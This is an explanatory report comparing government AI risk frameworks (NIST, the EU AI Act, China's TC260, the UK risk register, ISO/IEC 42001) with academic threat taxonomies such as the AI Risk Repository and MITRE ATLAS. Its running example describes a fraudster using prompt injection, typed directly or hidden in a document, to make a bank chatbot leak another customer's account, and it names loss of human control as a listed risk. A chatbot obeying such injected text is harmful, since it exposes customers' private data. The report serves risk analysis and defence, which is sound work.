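# Government AI risk frameworks and academic threat taxonomies: why they grew apart and what the gap costs

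## What are the two kinds of document, and what is each for?

Governments, standards bodies, researchers and security specialists publish two main kinds of document about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to handle them: risk frameworks and threat taxonomies. An AI risk framework, usually published by a government or standards body, sets out how an institution should judge and manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses, and who must do so. A threat taxonomy is a detailed, organized list of the ways AI systems can fail, be attacked or be used maliciously. Academics and security specialists write many of these lists.

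An organisation that uses AI will often want both kinds of document, since a procedure for handling dangers is of little use without some idea of what the dangers are. Moving between the two is often more than clerical work, because they use terms differently and divide the subject at different levels of detail.

### The basic terms

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that can look up customers' accounts. A fraudster types a message worded to make the chatbot reveal somebody else's account. The fraudster is a threat, meaning an actor, event or failure that could cause harm. The chatbot might also promise a customer a fee waiver that the bank has never offered, and that failure is a threat even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

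The chatbot obeys whoever is typing. This is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that a threat can exploit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes guidance on AI risk, keeps an online glossary of such terms. The most common definition in its *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses that a threat could either exploit or merely trigger, so a customer could also set one off by accident with an oddly phrased question.

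Harm is the damage itself. If the fraudster uses a stranger's balance and address to run a convincing scam, the stranger is harmed, and perhaps the bank is too. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the possible victims also include communities, society at large, the environment and the planet.

Risk is a possible harm considered with its likelihood and its severity. Leaked accounts might be rare but ruinous for the bank, while invented fee waivers might be frequent but cheap, so the bank has to consider both quantities before deciding where to spend its money. Two of the main official definitions nearly agree on this. NIST combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. The EU AI Act's definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers only harm, and combines its probability with its severity.

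A control reduces the likelihood or severity of a harm. The bank could make a leak less likely by restricting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's account, or less damaging by having it show only part of an address. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) likewise models controls as reductions in how often a loss occurs or how large it is.

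### What a framework is for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a good example of a government framework. It is voluntary and meant for any organisation, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST is now revising it. The working part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes that an organisation should reach. A bank that adopted the framework for a chatbot would write down who is responsible for finding, measuring and managing AI risks, and its executives would take responsibility for decisions about those risks. The bank would set and record its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. It would then record the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact of the chatbot, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.

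None of this mentions a fraudster, so the bank has to think of the fraudster itself or find him in another document. The Core does list broad subjects to examine, including security, fairness and environmental impact, but it gives no further detail. Apart from a cross-reference, its entry on privacy says only that the organisation should examine and document the system's privacy risk, so the bank must work out for itself what the privacy risks are.

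NIST also does not set a limit on acceptable risk. It leaves that to each organisation, reasoning that the acceptable level depends heavily on context and use. But it does say that development and deployment should stop safely where the risk is plainly unacceptable, for instance where severe harm is already happening.

The EU's AI Act does a similar job with the force of law. Several of the 68 definitions in Article 3 identify the people and companies that bear the Act's duties. The firm that developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name is the "provider", and the bank that uses it is the "deployer". Lawmakers also tend to classify events by their consequences, as the Act does in defining a "serious incident". An event qualifies if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect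 fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies whether the cause was an attacker or a faulty software update.

Huwyler, who teaches compliance and risk management at IE Law School in Madrid, complains that documents of this sort require organisations to assess risk without prescribing how. "Require" is slightly inaccurate for the NIST framework, which is voluntary, and some of the vagueness is deliberate, because a text meant for hospitals, banks and toy makers can hardly list the dangers specific to each. Huwyler is still right about the gap. A framework gives the bank a way to decide and a person who answers for the decision, but the content of the decision has to come from somewhere else.

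### What a taxonomy is for

It can come, for example, from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a list of attacks on AI systems that NIST also publishes. The list includes the fraudster's method, "prompt injection", in which an attacker writes input that makes the system do something its developers did not intend. The bank's engineers would also find membership inference under the heading "Privacy Compromises". In this attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the data that trained a model. If the model was trained on the records of people who had defaulted on loans, showing that a person's record was included is damaging because it reveals that they defaulted.

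A list of this kind is a hierarchy, in which each narrow entry belongs to a broader one, as membership inference belongs to privacy compromises. Granularity is how finely a list divides its subject. The NIST framework has one line on privacy, while Vassilev and colleagues put nine entries under privacy compromises for generative AI alone (systems that produce text, images and the like). Both are reasonable for their purpose, because an engineer who must test the chatbot needs much more detail than an executive who must sign off on privacy.

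In a real hierarchy, one attack can fall under several headings. Prompt injection has one reference number in this taxonomy but appears under four headings, because it can make a system unavailable, corrupt its answers, expose private data or turn it to misuse. "Model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three numbers, one for each heading it falls under. Anyone comparing two lists by counting their entries first has to decide how to count cases like these.

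Vassilev and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation on risk tolerance, for much the same reason that the framework makes none. They also explicitly exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, so their list does not cover the invented fee waiver. Their document is therefore an attack catalogue, a threat taxonomy limited to deliberate attacks on or through AI systems. Other taxonomies are broader, such as Huwyler's, which has a category for unreliable outputs where the fee waiver would fit.

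Researchers in the field have had to draw their own line between procedures and lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles a database of risks from 74 published lists. It includes documents that classify risks and excludes those about how organisations can assess them.

### One word for several risks, several words for one

Slattery and colleagues describe the vocabulary problem using a term from psychology, "jingle-jangle fallacies", which are the mistakes people make when one name covers different things or different names cover one thing. Their example is "privacy", which refers in one document to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance.

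Model leaks and state surveillance are both called privacy risks, but they have very little else in common. When a model leaks information, it reveals something its developer never wanted it to, and the developer can do something about that, for instance by removing personal records before training. A surveillance system that tracks a government's critics is working as its operator wishes. Cleaner training data would not protect those critics, who need limits on what the state may do. Slattery and colleagues classify the leak under "Privacy & security" and the surveillance under "Malicious actors & misuse". Leaks also take more than one form. Slattery and colleagues describe how Samsung employees who used ChatGPT for help with coding tasks accidentally passed confidential company material to OpenAI, with no attacker involved. A ministry and a software firm could therefore both truthfully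 report that they had examined and documented privacy risk, even though they had examined entirely different problems.

The opposite problem, several names for one risk, is easier to spot and probably less dangerous, but it makes searching harder. The law firm summary Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) notes that NIST uses "confabulation" for what most people call "hallucination", the confident presentation of false content. Huwyler uses "factual hallucination", and Slattery and colleagues use "false or misleading information". The bank's imaginary fee waiver could go under any of these names, and someone who searched for only one would miss documents that use the others.

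The basic terms are also used inconsistently. NIST's entry for *threat* gathers 22 definitions from the agency's publications. Most are near copies of one another, but one defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is half of what NIST elsewhere means by risk. Only twelve of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues collected define risk explicitly, and most of those combine likelihood with severity. But the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used the word for harmful outcomes, and other authors used it for the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

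The repository records neither likelihood nor severity, so under the stricter definition most of its 1,725 "risks" are threats or harms. A bank can use the list to identify possible problems, but not to decide which to prioritize.

Two parties may share a definition of risk but measure harm to different people. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots, spam filters and computer games among the applications that present no particular risk. A bank whose chatbot can open accounts might consider it risky, and both could be right because, as Huwyler points out, the AI Act grades harm to society, not an organisation's own exposure.

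Huwyler describes the result as a "language barrier" between security teams, who talk about weaknesses in algorithms, and legal and compliance staff, who talk about duties and liability. He doesn't measure this barrier, and he proposes his own taxonomy as the remedy, so his account of how serious the problem is deserves some caution. The documents themselves do, at least, use different vocabularies.

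### Where the division blurs

The usual labels for the two kinds of document, "government" and "academic", only roughly describe who wrote them. Two of the best-known lists come from bodies that are neither. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security practitioners, publishes a top-ten list of weaknesses in applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some of Vassilev's co-authors on the NIST document came from Northeastern University, the technology company Cisco and the UK's AI Security Institute. Of the 74 documents in the repository, 40 had a corresponding author at a university, 15 came from industry, and 18 came from governments, international organisations or non-governmental bodies, including a Chinese national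 standards committee.

The contents overlap too. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), issued in July as a companion to the framework, lists risks such as confabulation, as a taxonomy would. The April draft listed twelve, and NIST asked readers whether to sort them further. Vassilev and colleagues, in turn, go beyond classifying attacks and describe ways to blunt each type.

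You can't tell the two kinds of document apart by their titles. Slattery and colleagues call the lists in their collection "frameworks" and "taxonomies" almost interchangeably, and Huwyler calls his work a taxonomy, a framework and an ontology (strictly, a machine-readable vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them).

A framework helps an institution reach a decision about AI risk and name the person accountable for it, while a taxonomy helps people recognise a particular danger and distinguish it from similar ones. One agency can publish both, and one document can do a little of each, but the two purposes call for different categories. A framework works better with categories broad enough to suit every organisation and outlast a few generations of technology, whereas a taxonomy works better with categories narrow enough to test for.

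The rest of this report covers how governments sort AI risks, what the detailed lists contain, and why the people who wrote them worked so separately. It then covers how poorly the results match and how the mismatch harms those who defend AI systems, regulate them or plan for national emergencies. It ends by comparing three options, which are to build a single hierarchy, maintain links between separate lists, or accept that some of the difference exists for good reason.

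## How do governments classify AI risk?

The main official documents on AI risk classify different things. EU lawmakers sorted AI systems by what people use them for, then added a separate class for the most capable models. NIST names the qualities that make a system trustworthy and leaves each organisation to judge its own systems. A Chinese standards committee lists the dangers of AI and has begun to grade them. The UK government ranks national emergencies, some of which AI could cause or worsen.

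### NIST's functions and characteristics

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At a bank with a chatbot, for example, governing would mean setting policies and naming the people responsible for all the bank's AI systems. The bank can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. Staff would map the chatbot's risks by establishing what it is for and whom it could affect, measure them by testing it and tracking the results, and manage them by deciding what to fix first and funding the work. NIST splits each function into categories and subcategories, but warns that the resulting actions are not a checklist and don't necessarily have to be done in order.

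The functions group the bank's tasks rather than its risks. NIST comes closest to classifying risks in its list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. NIST argues that neglecting any of them can make harm more likely or more severe. An invented fee waiver is a failure of validity, while a leaked account is a failure of both security and privacy.

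The characteristics can conflict. A technique that protects privacy may make a model less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect how fairly it treats people. NIST points out that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but can't resolve it, because the right balance depends on the values at stake. So two banks could follow the framework carefully and still rank the risks of similar chatbots differently.

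The bank assigns the ratings itself, and the framework gives a few hints on where to start. A system that learned from personal data, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve more attention at first than one that interacts only with other machines and learned from data such as measurements of the physical environment. A high rating means more urgent work inside the bank, but NIST cannot punish a bank that ignores it. Legislators can give the framework legal weight. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a technical program manager's comparison of the main governance documents, notes that Colorado's original AI Act let companies use the framework as the basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

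NIST's framework lists a few common concerns about attacks in a single sentence: inputs designed to fool a model ("adversarial examples"), tampering with training data ("data poisoning"), and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property. It then refers organisations to NIST's general cybersecurity guidance.

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, but a revision is already under way. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In August 2026 the notice still listed the revised version as "in progress". *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's retitled topic page on AI, still listed the framework when NIST last changed the page on 30 September 2026. Version 1.0 therefore appears to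 remain the current edition. NIST has meanwhile started work on narrower guidance. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

A NIST "profile" applies the general framework to a particular technology, sector or use. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group them, adapted partly from an international scientific report that the UK government published.

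| Risk area | What it covers | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons knowledge | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content in a confident tone | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or re-identification of personal data | All three groups |
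| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing power | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups; outputs that are too alike | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement or undue aversion | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production of misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
| Information security | Help for hackers; new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse |
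| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse imagery of children; intimate images of adults without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable data or parts from other suppliers | Malfunction |

NIST says it named some risks on the list after the outcome and others after the source or the thing at risk, so one event can belong in several places. "Information security" covers both a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank and one who breaks into the bank's AI, which call for different defences and probably different teams. The suggested groups are also a little strange. Someone who grows too attached to a chatbot has not misused it in any ordinary sense, yet NIST groups that risk with weapons and hacking. It presents this grouping as only one possibility and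 lets organisations choose their own.

NIST also limited the Profile to risks for which evidence already existed in 2024. It explicitly left out speculative risks that more advanced systems might bring, so the Profile has no entry for an AI system that escapes human control. This rule keeps out guesswork, but it makes the list go out of date quickly. On biological weapons, for example, the Profile relies on studies which found that the language models of the time offered minimal help beyond a search engine, and today's models are far more capable. NIST promised that later revisions would add risks as evidence appeared.

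The Profile links each risk to some of the seven characteristics and suggests more than two hundred actions, by Dhiman's count, arranged under the four functions. The actions don't cover the twelve risks evenly. NIST acknowledges that they mainly address the subjects on which the public working group it drew on concentrated: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release and disclosing incidents. An organisation worried about environmental damage would find the risk defined but might find less advice on what to do about it.

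### The AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act is binding and mostly classifies AI by use. It bans the practices in its top tier, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to manipulate them into harmful choices. High-risk uses, the next tier, are legal but carry heavy duties. Some other uses require only disclosure, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Most remaining AI falls into a minimal-risk tier that the Act leaves largely unregulated.

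A bank could have systems in several tiers of the European Union's AI Act. Its chatbot needs little more than a notice that it is a chatbot. Software that judges whether a person is creditworthy is high-risk because it controls access to an essential service, but the Act exempts software that detects financial fraud. Cameras that identify people at a distance are also high-risk where the law allows them. *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) does not count face recognition as high-risk if it only confirms that a customer is who she claims to be.

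Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends mostly on Annex III, which covers essential services, biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. AI can also be high-risk under Annex I if it serves as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

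Lawmakers wrote the list of high-risk areas in Annex III, but the provider of a system first decides whether that system is high-risk. A provider may conclude that its system falls within an Annex III area but poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning before selling the system, show that documentation to the authorities on request and register the system, according to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles. EU negotiators restored the registration duty during the 2026 amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* timeline. The Act originally gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk. New guidelines were still in draft in July, the law firm Paul,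 Weiss reported.

Because the credit software is classed as high-risk, its provider must run a risk-management system, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the software so that people can oversee it. The provider must also show that the software meets the requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. One article on accuracy and cybersecurity names types of attack, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. That article applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not normally cover the bank's chatbot.

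Dhiman and several legal scholars he cites criticise this approach as too static. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list. Nobody has to measure how likely the bank's own software is to hurt anyone. A carefully built credit model and a carelessly built one fall in the same tier, and a dangerous new use may stay off the list until somebody amends it.

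Lawmakers did consider probability and severity, but they did it once for a whole class of uses instead of asking every company to do it alone. The bank can look up its credit software in an afternoon, and it can't use an optimistic estimate to get a lower tier, except through the documented exemption. NIST's approach is more sensitive to circumstances but relies on the bank to be honest about them. A list seems more workable for a law that must treat competitors alike, provided someone keeps it up to date.

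EU negotiators also reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later. The categories hardly changed, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, notes that the list of banned practices grew from eight to ten. The new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

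### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Classifying by use works less well for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The model behind a bank's chatbot might also write software, tutor children and summarise medical notes. EU lawmakers therefore classified these models separately, by capability. A model has "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could cause harm across the EU market through the many products that depend on it.

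The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 delay did not affect them.

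An operation count has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a rough stand-in for danger, since two models with the same count can have very different abilities, and it gives no hint about what might go wrong. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies part of that. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in the class must assess:

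- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and decide in advance what level of each risk would be unacceptable. In practice, each developer rates the risk of its own model, and the Commission supervises this class of models.

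The Code's four risks overlap only partly with NIST's twelve. Weapons appear in both lists, and cyber offence corresponds to half of NIST's "information security". Loss of control is a core subject for the EU, but NIST excluded it as speculative. Confabulation is on NIST's list but not the Code's, although a bank is much more likely to have a model invent a fee waiver than escape human control. Both choices make sense because NIST wrote for any organisation that uses generative AI, while the Code is for a handful of companies whose models could do damage on a very large scale.

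### China's classes and grades

China's AI Safety Governance Framework resembles a threat taxonomy more than the American or European documents do. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a cybersecurity standards body that works closely with the country's internet regulator. The framework is a technical document without the force of law.

The first version, TC260 (2024), divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology and are grouped under models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. Application risks come from how people use it and are grouped under cyberspace, the real world, cognition, and ethics. These seven headings contain 26 entries, each with a short explanation. The bank's fee waiver would count as "unreliable output", and the leaked account would count as "data leakage", which can result from, for example, "deceptive interactions". Pasting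 confidential files into a chatbot at work has a separate entry, under cyberspace. NIST's framework covers these privacy problems under one characteristic.

Governments also differ in what they want to protect. TC260 lists the risk that other countries' export restrictions will cut off China's supply of chips and software, along with "cognitive warfare" and threats to "ideological security". These entries matter a great deal to the officials TC260 writes for but are of little use to a bank in Frankfurt.

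Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260 kept the overall structure and added a third class, "derivative" risks. These are the broader effects of adopting AI on a large scale, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and damage to education. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the first version already included this class. The 2024 text has only two classes, but it lists upheaval in employment and the possibility of AI seizing control from humans under "ethical risks", which may explain the mistake. The third class therefore combines new material with risks that TC260 had already listed elsewhere.

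In a larger change, TC260 now grades risks as well as sorting them, using five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot at one small bank would presumably rank below the same chatbot at every bank in the country. None of these criteria directly measures likelihood, and scale and setting mainly affect how bad a failure would be, so the levels may rank severity more than risk in the usual sense.

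It isn't yet clear who will assign the levels or what will follow from them. SESEC reports that TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard on how to classify and grade AI applications, which suggests that the levels had names before there was a settled method for assigning them. The first version hinted at possible consequences by proposing that developers register systems that pass some threshold of computing and reasoning power or serve particular industries.

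In version 2.0, TC260 also replaced its separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users with guidelines for each stage of a system's life, from research through deployment to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, such as keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model if a new one goes wrong. The bank could now look up what to do at a given stage, but would have to work out for itself which department should do it.

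### The UK's register of emergencies

The UK government uses its national risk assessment to classify emergencies that could strike the whole country. It keeps the full assessment secret and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version of an event that officials consider plausible, such as a severe pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid.

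Officials score every scenario from one to five for likelihood and for impact, then plot it on a grid. In the 2025 register, the lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2% and the highest means a chance above 25%. Officials assess likelihood over two years for malicious acts and five years for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious intentions are harder to forecast. The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and includes deaths and injuries, economic cost and disruption to essential services. Government departments use the results to plan and to decide which emergency capabilities to fund, but a high score creates no duties for companies that make AI.

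AI has no square of its own on that grid, the only official scheme described here that puts numbers on likelihood. The government treats AI, like antibiotic resistance, as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that gradually weakens the country or makes other emergencies worse. The 2023 register listed AI this way, and a separate analysis of chronic risks followed in July 2025. An AI-assisted attack on a bank would presumably enter the register as a cyber attack. That is reasonable for planners, because they would need much the same ambulances and backup systems whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code.

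### A standard for organisations

Many organisations also rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard and not a government text. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It applies to an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The standard also has a short list of risk sources, such as "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes.

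An organisation can hire an accredited auditor to check that it meets the standard. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a check every year. It is evidence that the bank has a working process, but it doesn't make the bank's credit software legal in the EU. The standard doesn't define which risks are high or unacceptable, because that depends on laws, contracts and circumstances, so a well-run process could still approve a product that breaks the AI Act.

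### Where the detail stops

| Instrument | What it classifies | Categories | Who assigns them | What follows | Most specific level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | An organisation's systems and its work on them | Four functions, seven characteristics | The organisation | Internal priorities | A characteristic, with a few example attacks |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Risks of generative AI | Twelve areas | NIST names them; the organisation rates them | Voluntary actions | A risk area and its description |
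| EU AI Act, systems | Uses of AI | Banned, high-risk, openness duties, minimal | Lawmakers by list; the provider applies it first | A ban or legal duties | An intended use, such as credit scoring |
| EU AI Act and Code, models | General-purpose models | With or without systemic risk; four named risks | Operation count or Commission; the developer rates each risk | Testing, mitigation, security | A broad danger, such as cyber offence |
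| China's Framework 2.0 | Dangers of AI | Three classes, five levels | TC260 names them; grading method unsettled | Recommended measures | A named danger, such as data leakage |
| UK National Risk Register | National emergencies | Two scores from one to five | Government officials | Emergency planning | A worst-case scenario, with AI as a long-term theme |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Nine objectives, 38 controls | The organisation; an auditor checks | A certificate | A control or a general source of risk |

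These levels differ in how they cover prompt injection, such as when the fraudster types a trick message into the bank's chatbot. NIST explains prompt injection in the Profile under information security but doesn't give it a separate entry. EU lawmakers named inputs designed to make a model err, but only in the rules for high-risk systems. TC260's first version has an entry for attackers who craft inputs to mislead or manipulate a model, but it doesn't distinguish prompt injection from other such attacks. The UK's planners would consider the attack only if it grew into a national emergency. ISO/IEC 42001 would lead the bank to set up a process that might or might not discover the attack.

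An engineer who has to test the chatbot needs more detail than this, because the attack has variants that need different tests. For example, the fraudster might type the message directly or hide it in a document that the chatbot will later read.

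## What do the detailed threat taxonomies contain?

An engineer can find both versions of that attack in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has separate entries for instructions that an attacker types and instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ATLAS is much less useful to an official who wants to know whether chatbots make people lonely or put translators out of work, and who needs a list of harms instead. Most threat taxonomies mainly cover either the harms that AI may do to people and society, whatever the cause, or attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses that make those attacks possible.

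### Early lists of harms

The first academic lists dealt with different worries. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy identified eight pathways by which an AI system might become dangerous. He sorted them by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment, or the system itself). Slattery and colleagues illustrate the pathway for deliberate acts after deployment with the example of someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain.

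*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, and groups threats by whether they affect digital, physical or political security. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks from language models, grouped into six areas that include discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Their 2022 version also separated observed risks from anticipated ones, a small step towards estimating how likely each risk is.

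Later taxonomies sort risks in other ways. IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts them by where they originate, such as in the training data or in the model's output, according to a survey of the field by Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. Another taxonomy, with nine categories of harm and 69 subcategories, is based on the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of more than 2,200 AI incidents covered by the media. The advantage of starting from incidents is that every harm listed has happened to somebody, but such a list will be slow to include dangers that journalists can't see.

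### How the AI Risk Repository collected 74 lists

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues set out to gather the broad classifications of AI risk into one database, the AI Risk Repository. They searched an index of academic research and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that mentioned AI, risk and a framework or review. They also followed citations and asked experts. These searches produced 17,288 unique records.

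The team screened fewer than half of the records. Two reviewers marked records as relevant or irrelevant, and software learned from their choices to move the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped when 50 records in a row were irrelevant and some other conditions were met, which left 9,343 records unscreened. This saved a lot of work, but it also meant that a relevant paper could have gone unscreened if the software ranked it too low. The team had picked four key papers to check for this, and a bug in the first model pushed one of them several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, and the missing paper came up almost at once.

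The researchers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts, authors and members of the public recommended another 122 documents by December 2025, and 31 of those qualified, bringing the total to 74. The collection consists of 26 preprints, 25 peer-reviewed articles, 15 reports and 8 conference papers. All but five appeared after 2020. In 27 of the documents, the authors never defined what type of AI they meant.

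The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents. This total includes repeats because the team copied each document's categories and subcategories as written. A danger that appears in thirty lists can be counted thirty times, and "privacy risks" can be counted once as a heading and again for each item beneath it.

The exclusions limit what readers can learn from the database. Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single sector, location, AI tool or category of risk. After registering their research plan, they also excluded documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it, to keep only the most relevant documents. Such late changes are a weakness in a systematic review, though the team reports them openly. The rule about assessment processes removes the procedural half of what governments publish. The rule about single categories would presumably remove a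 pure attack catalogue too, since it covers only security. Later studies that use the Repository as a benchmark have both gaps.

### The Repository's two classifications

Slattery and colleagues found that some authors had classified the causes of risk and others the results, and that neither scheme would fit inside the other, so they built two taxonomies. They started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy for causes and Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy for results. In each case they sorted a sample of risks, changed the categories to include whatever didn't fit, and repeated the process until the categories no longer needed changing.

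The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of these three categories has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The leaked bank account would be classed as human, intentional and post-deployment, and the invented fee waiver as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

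The team could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way (86%). Most of the rest either lacked the necessary information or weren't risks, such as an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation". AI systems were the stated cause of 42% of the classified risks and humans of 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. About 62% arose after deployment and 13% before it. These figures reflect what authors chose to write about, not how often real accidents happen.

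The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers did not fit well into Weidinger's six areas, so the team expanded them into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaks or inference of sensitive information; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
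| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared picture of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
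| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; opacity; AI welfare and rights; risks from many AI systems interacting |

Here the team classified 1,506 risks, or 87%. Documents covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than three-quarters covered AI system safety, but only 7% covered interactions between AI systems and 3% covered AI welfare.

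A single reviewer classified each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and assigned it to the single best-fitting subdomain even when several applied. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The MIT AI Risk Repository website offers a separate ranking of risks by 272 experts, which might partly make up for the database's lack of severity ratings. The website gives the number of source documents as 65 instead of 74, so anyone who cites the database should say which version they used.

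### MITRE ATLAS

One of the Repository's 24 subdomains covers weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them. MITRE's ATLAS is an entire catalogue of them. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers break into ordinary computer networks, and used the same levels. A tactic is something the attacker is trying to achieve, such as stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve it, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Each case study traces one attack through the techniques used.

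MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers ways of gaining access to the model, such as querying it as an ordinary customer or obtaining a full copy. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as tampering with the model or building a substitute model to practise on.

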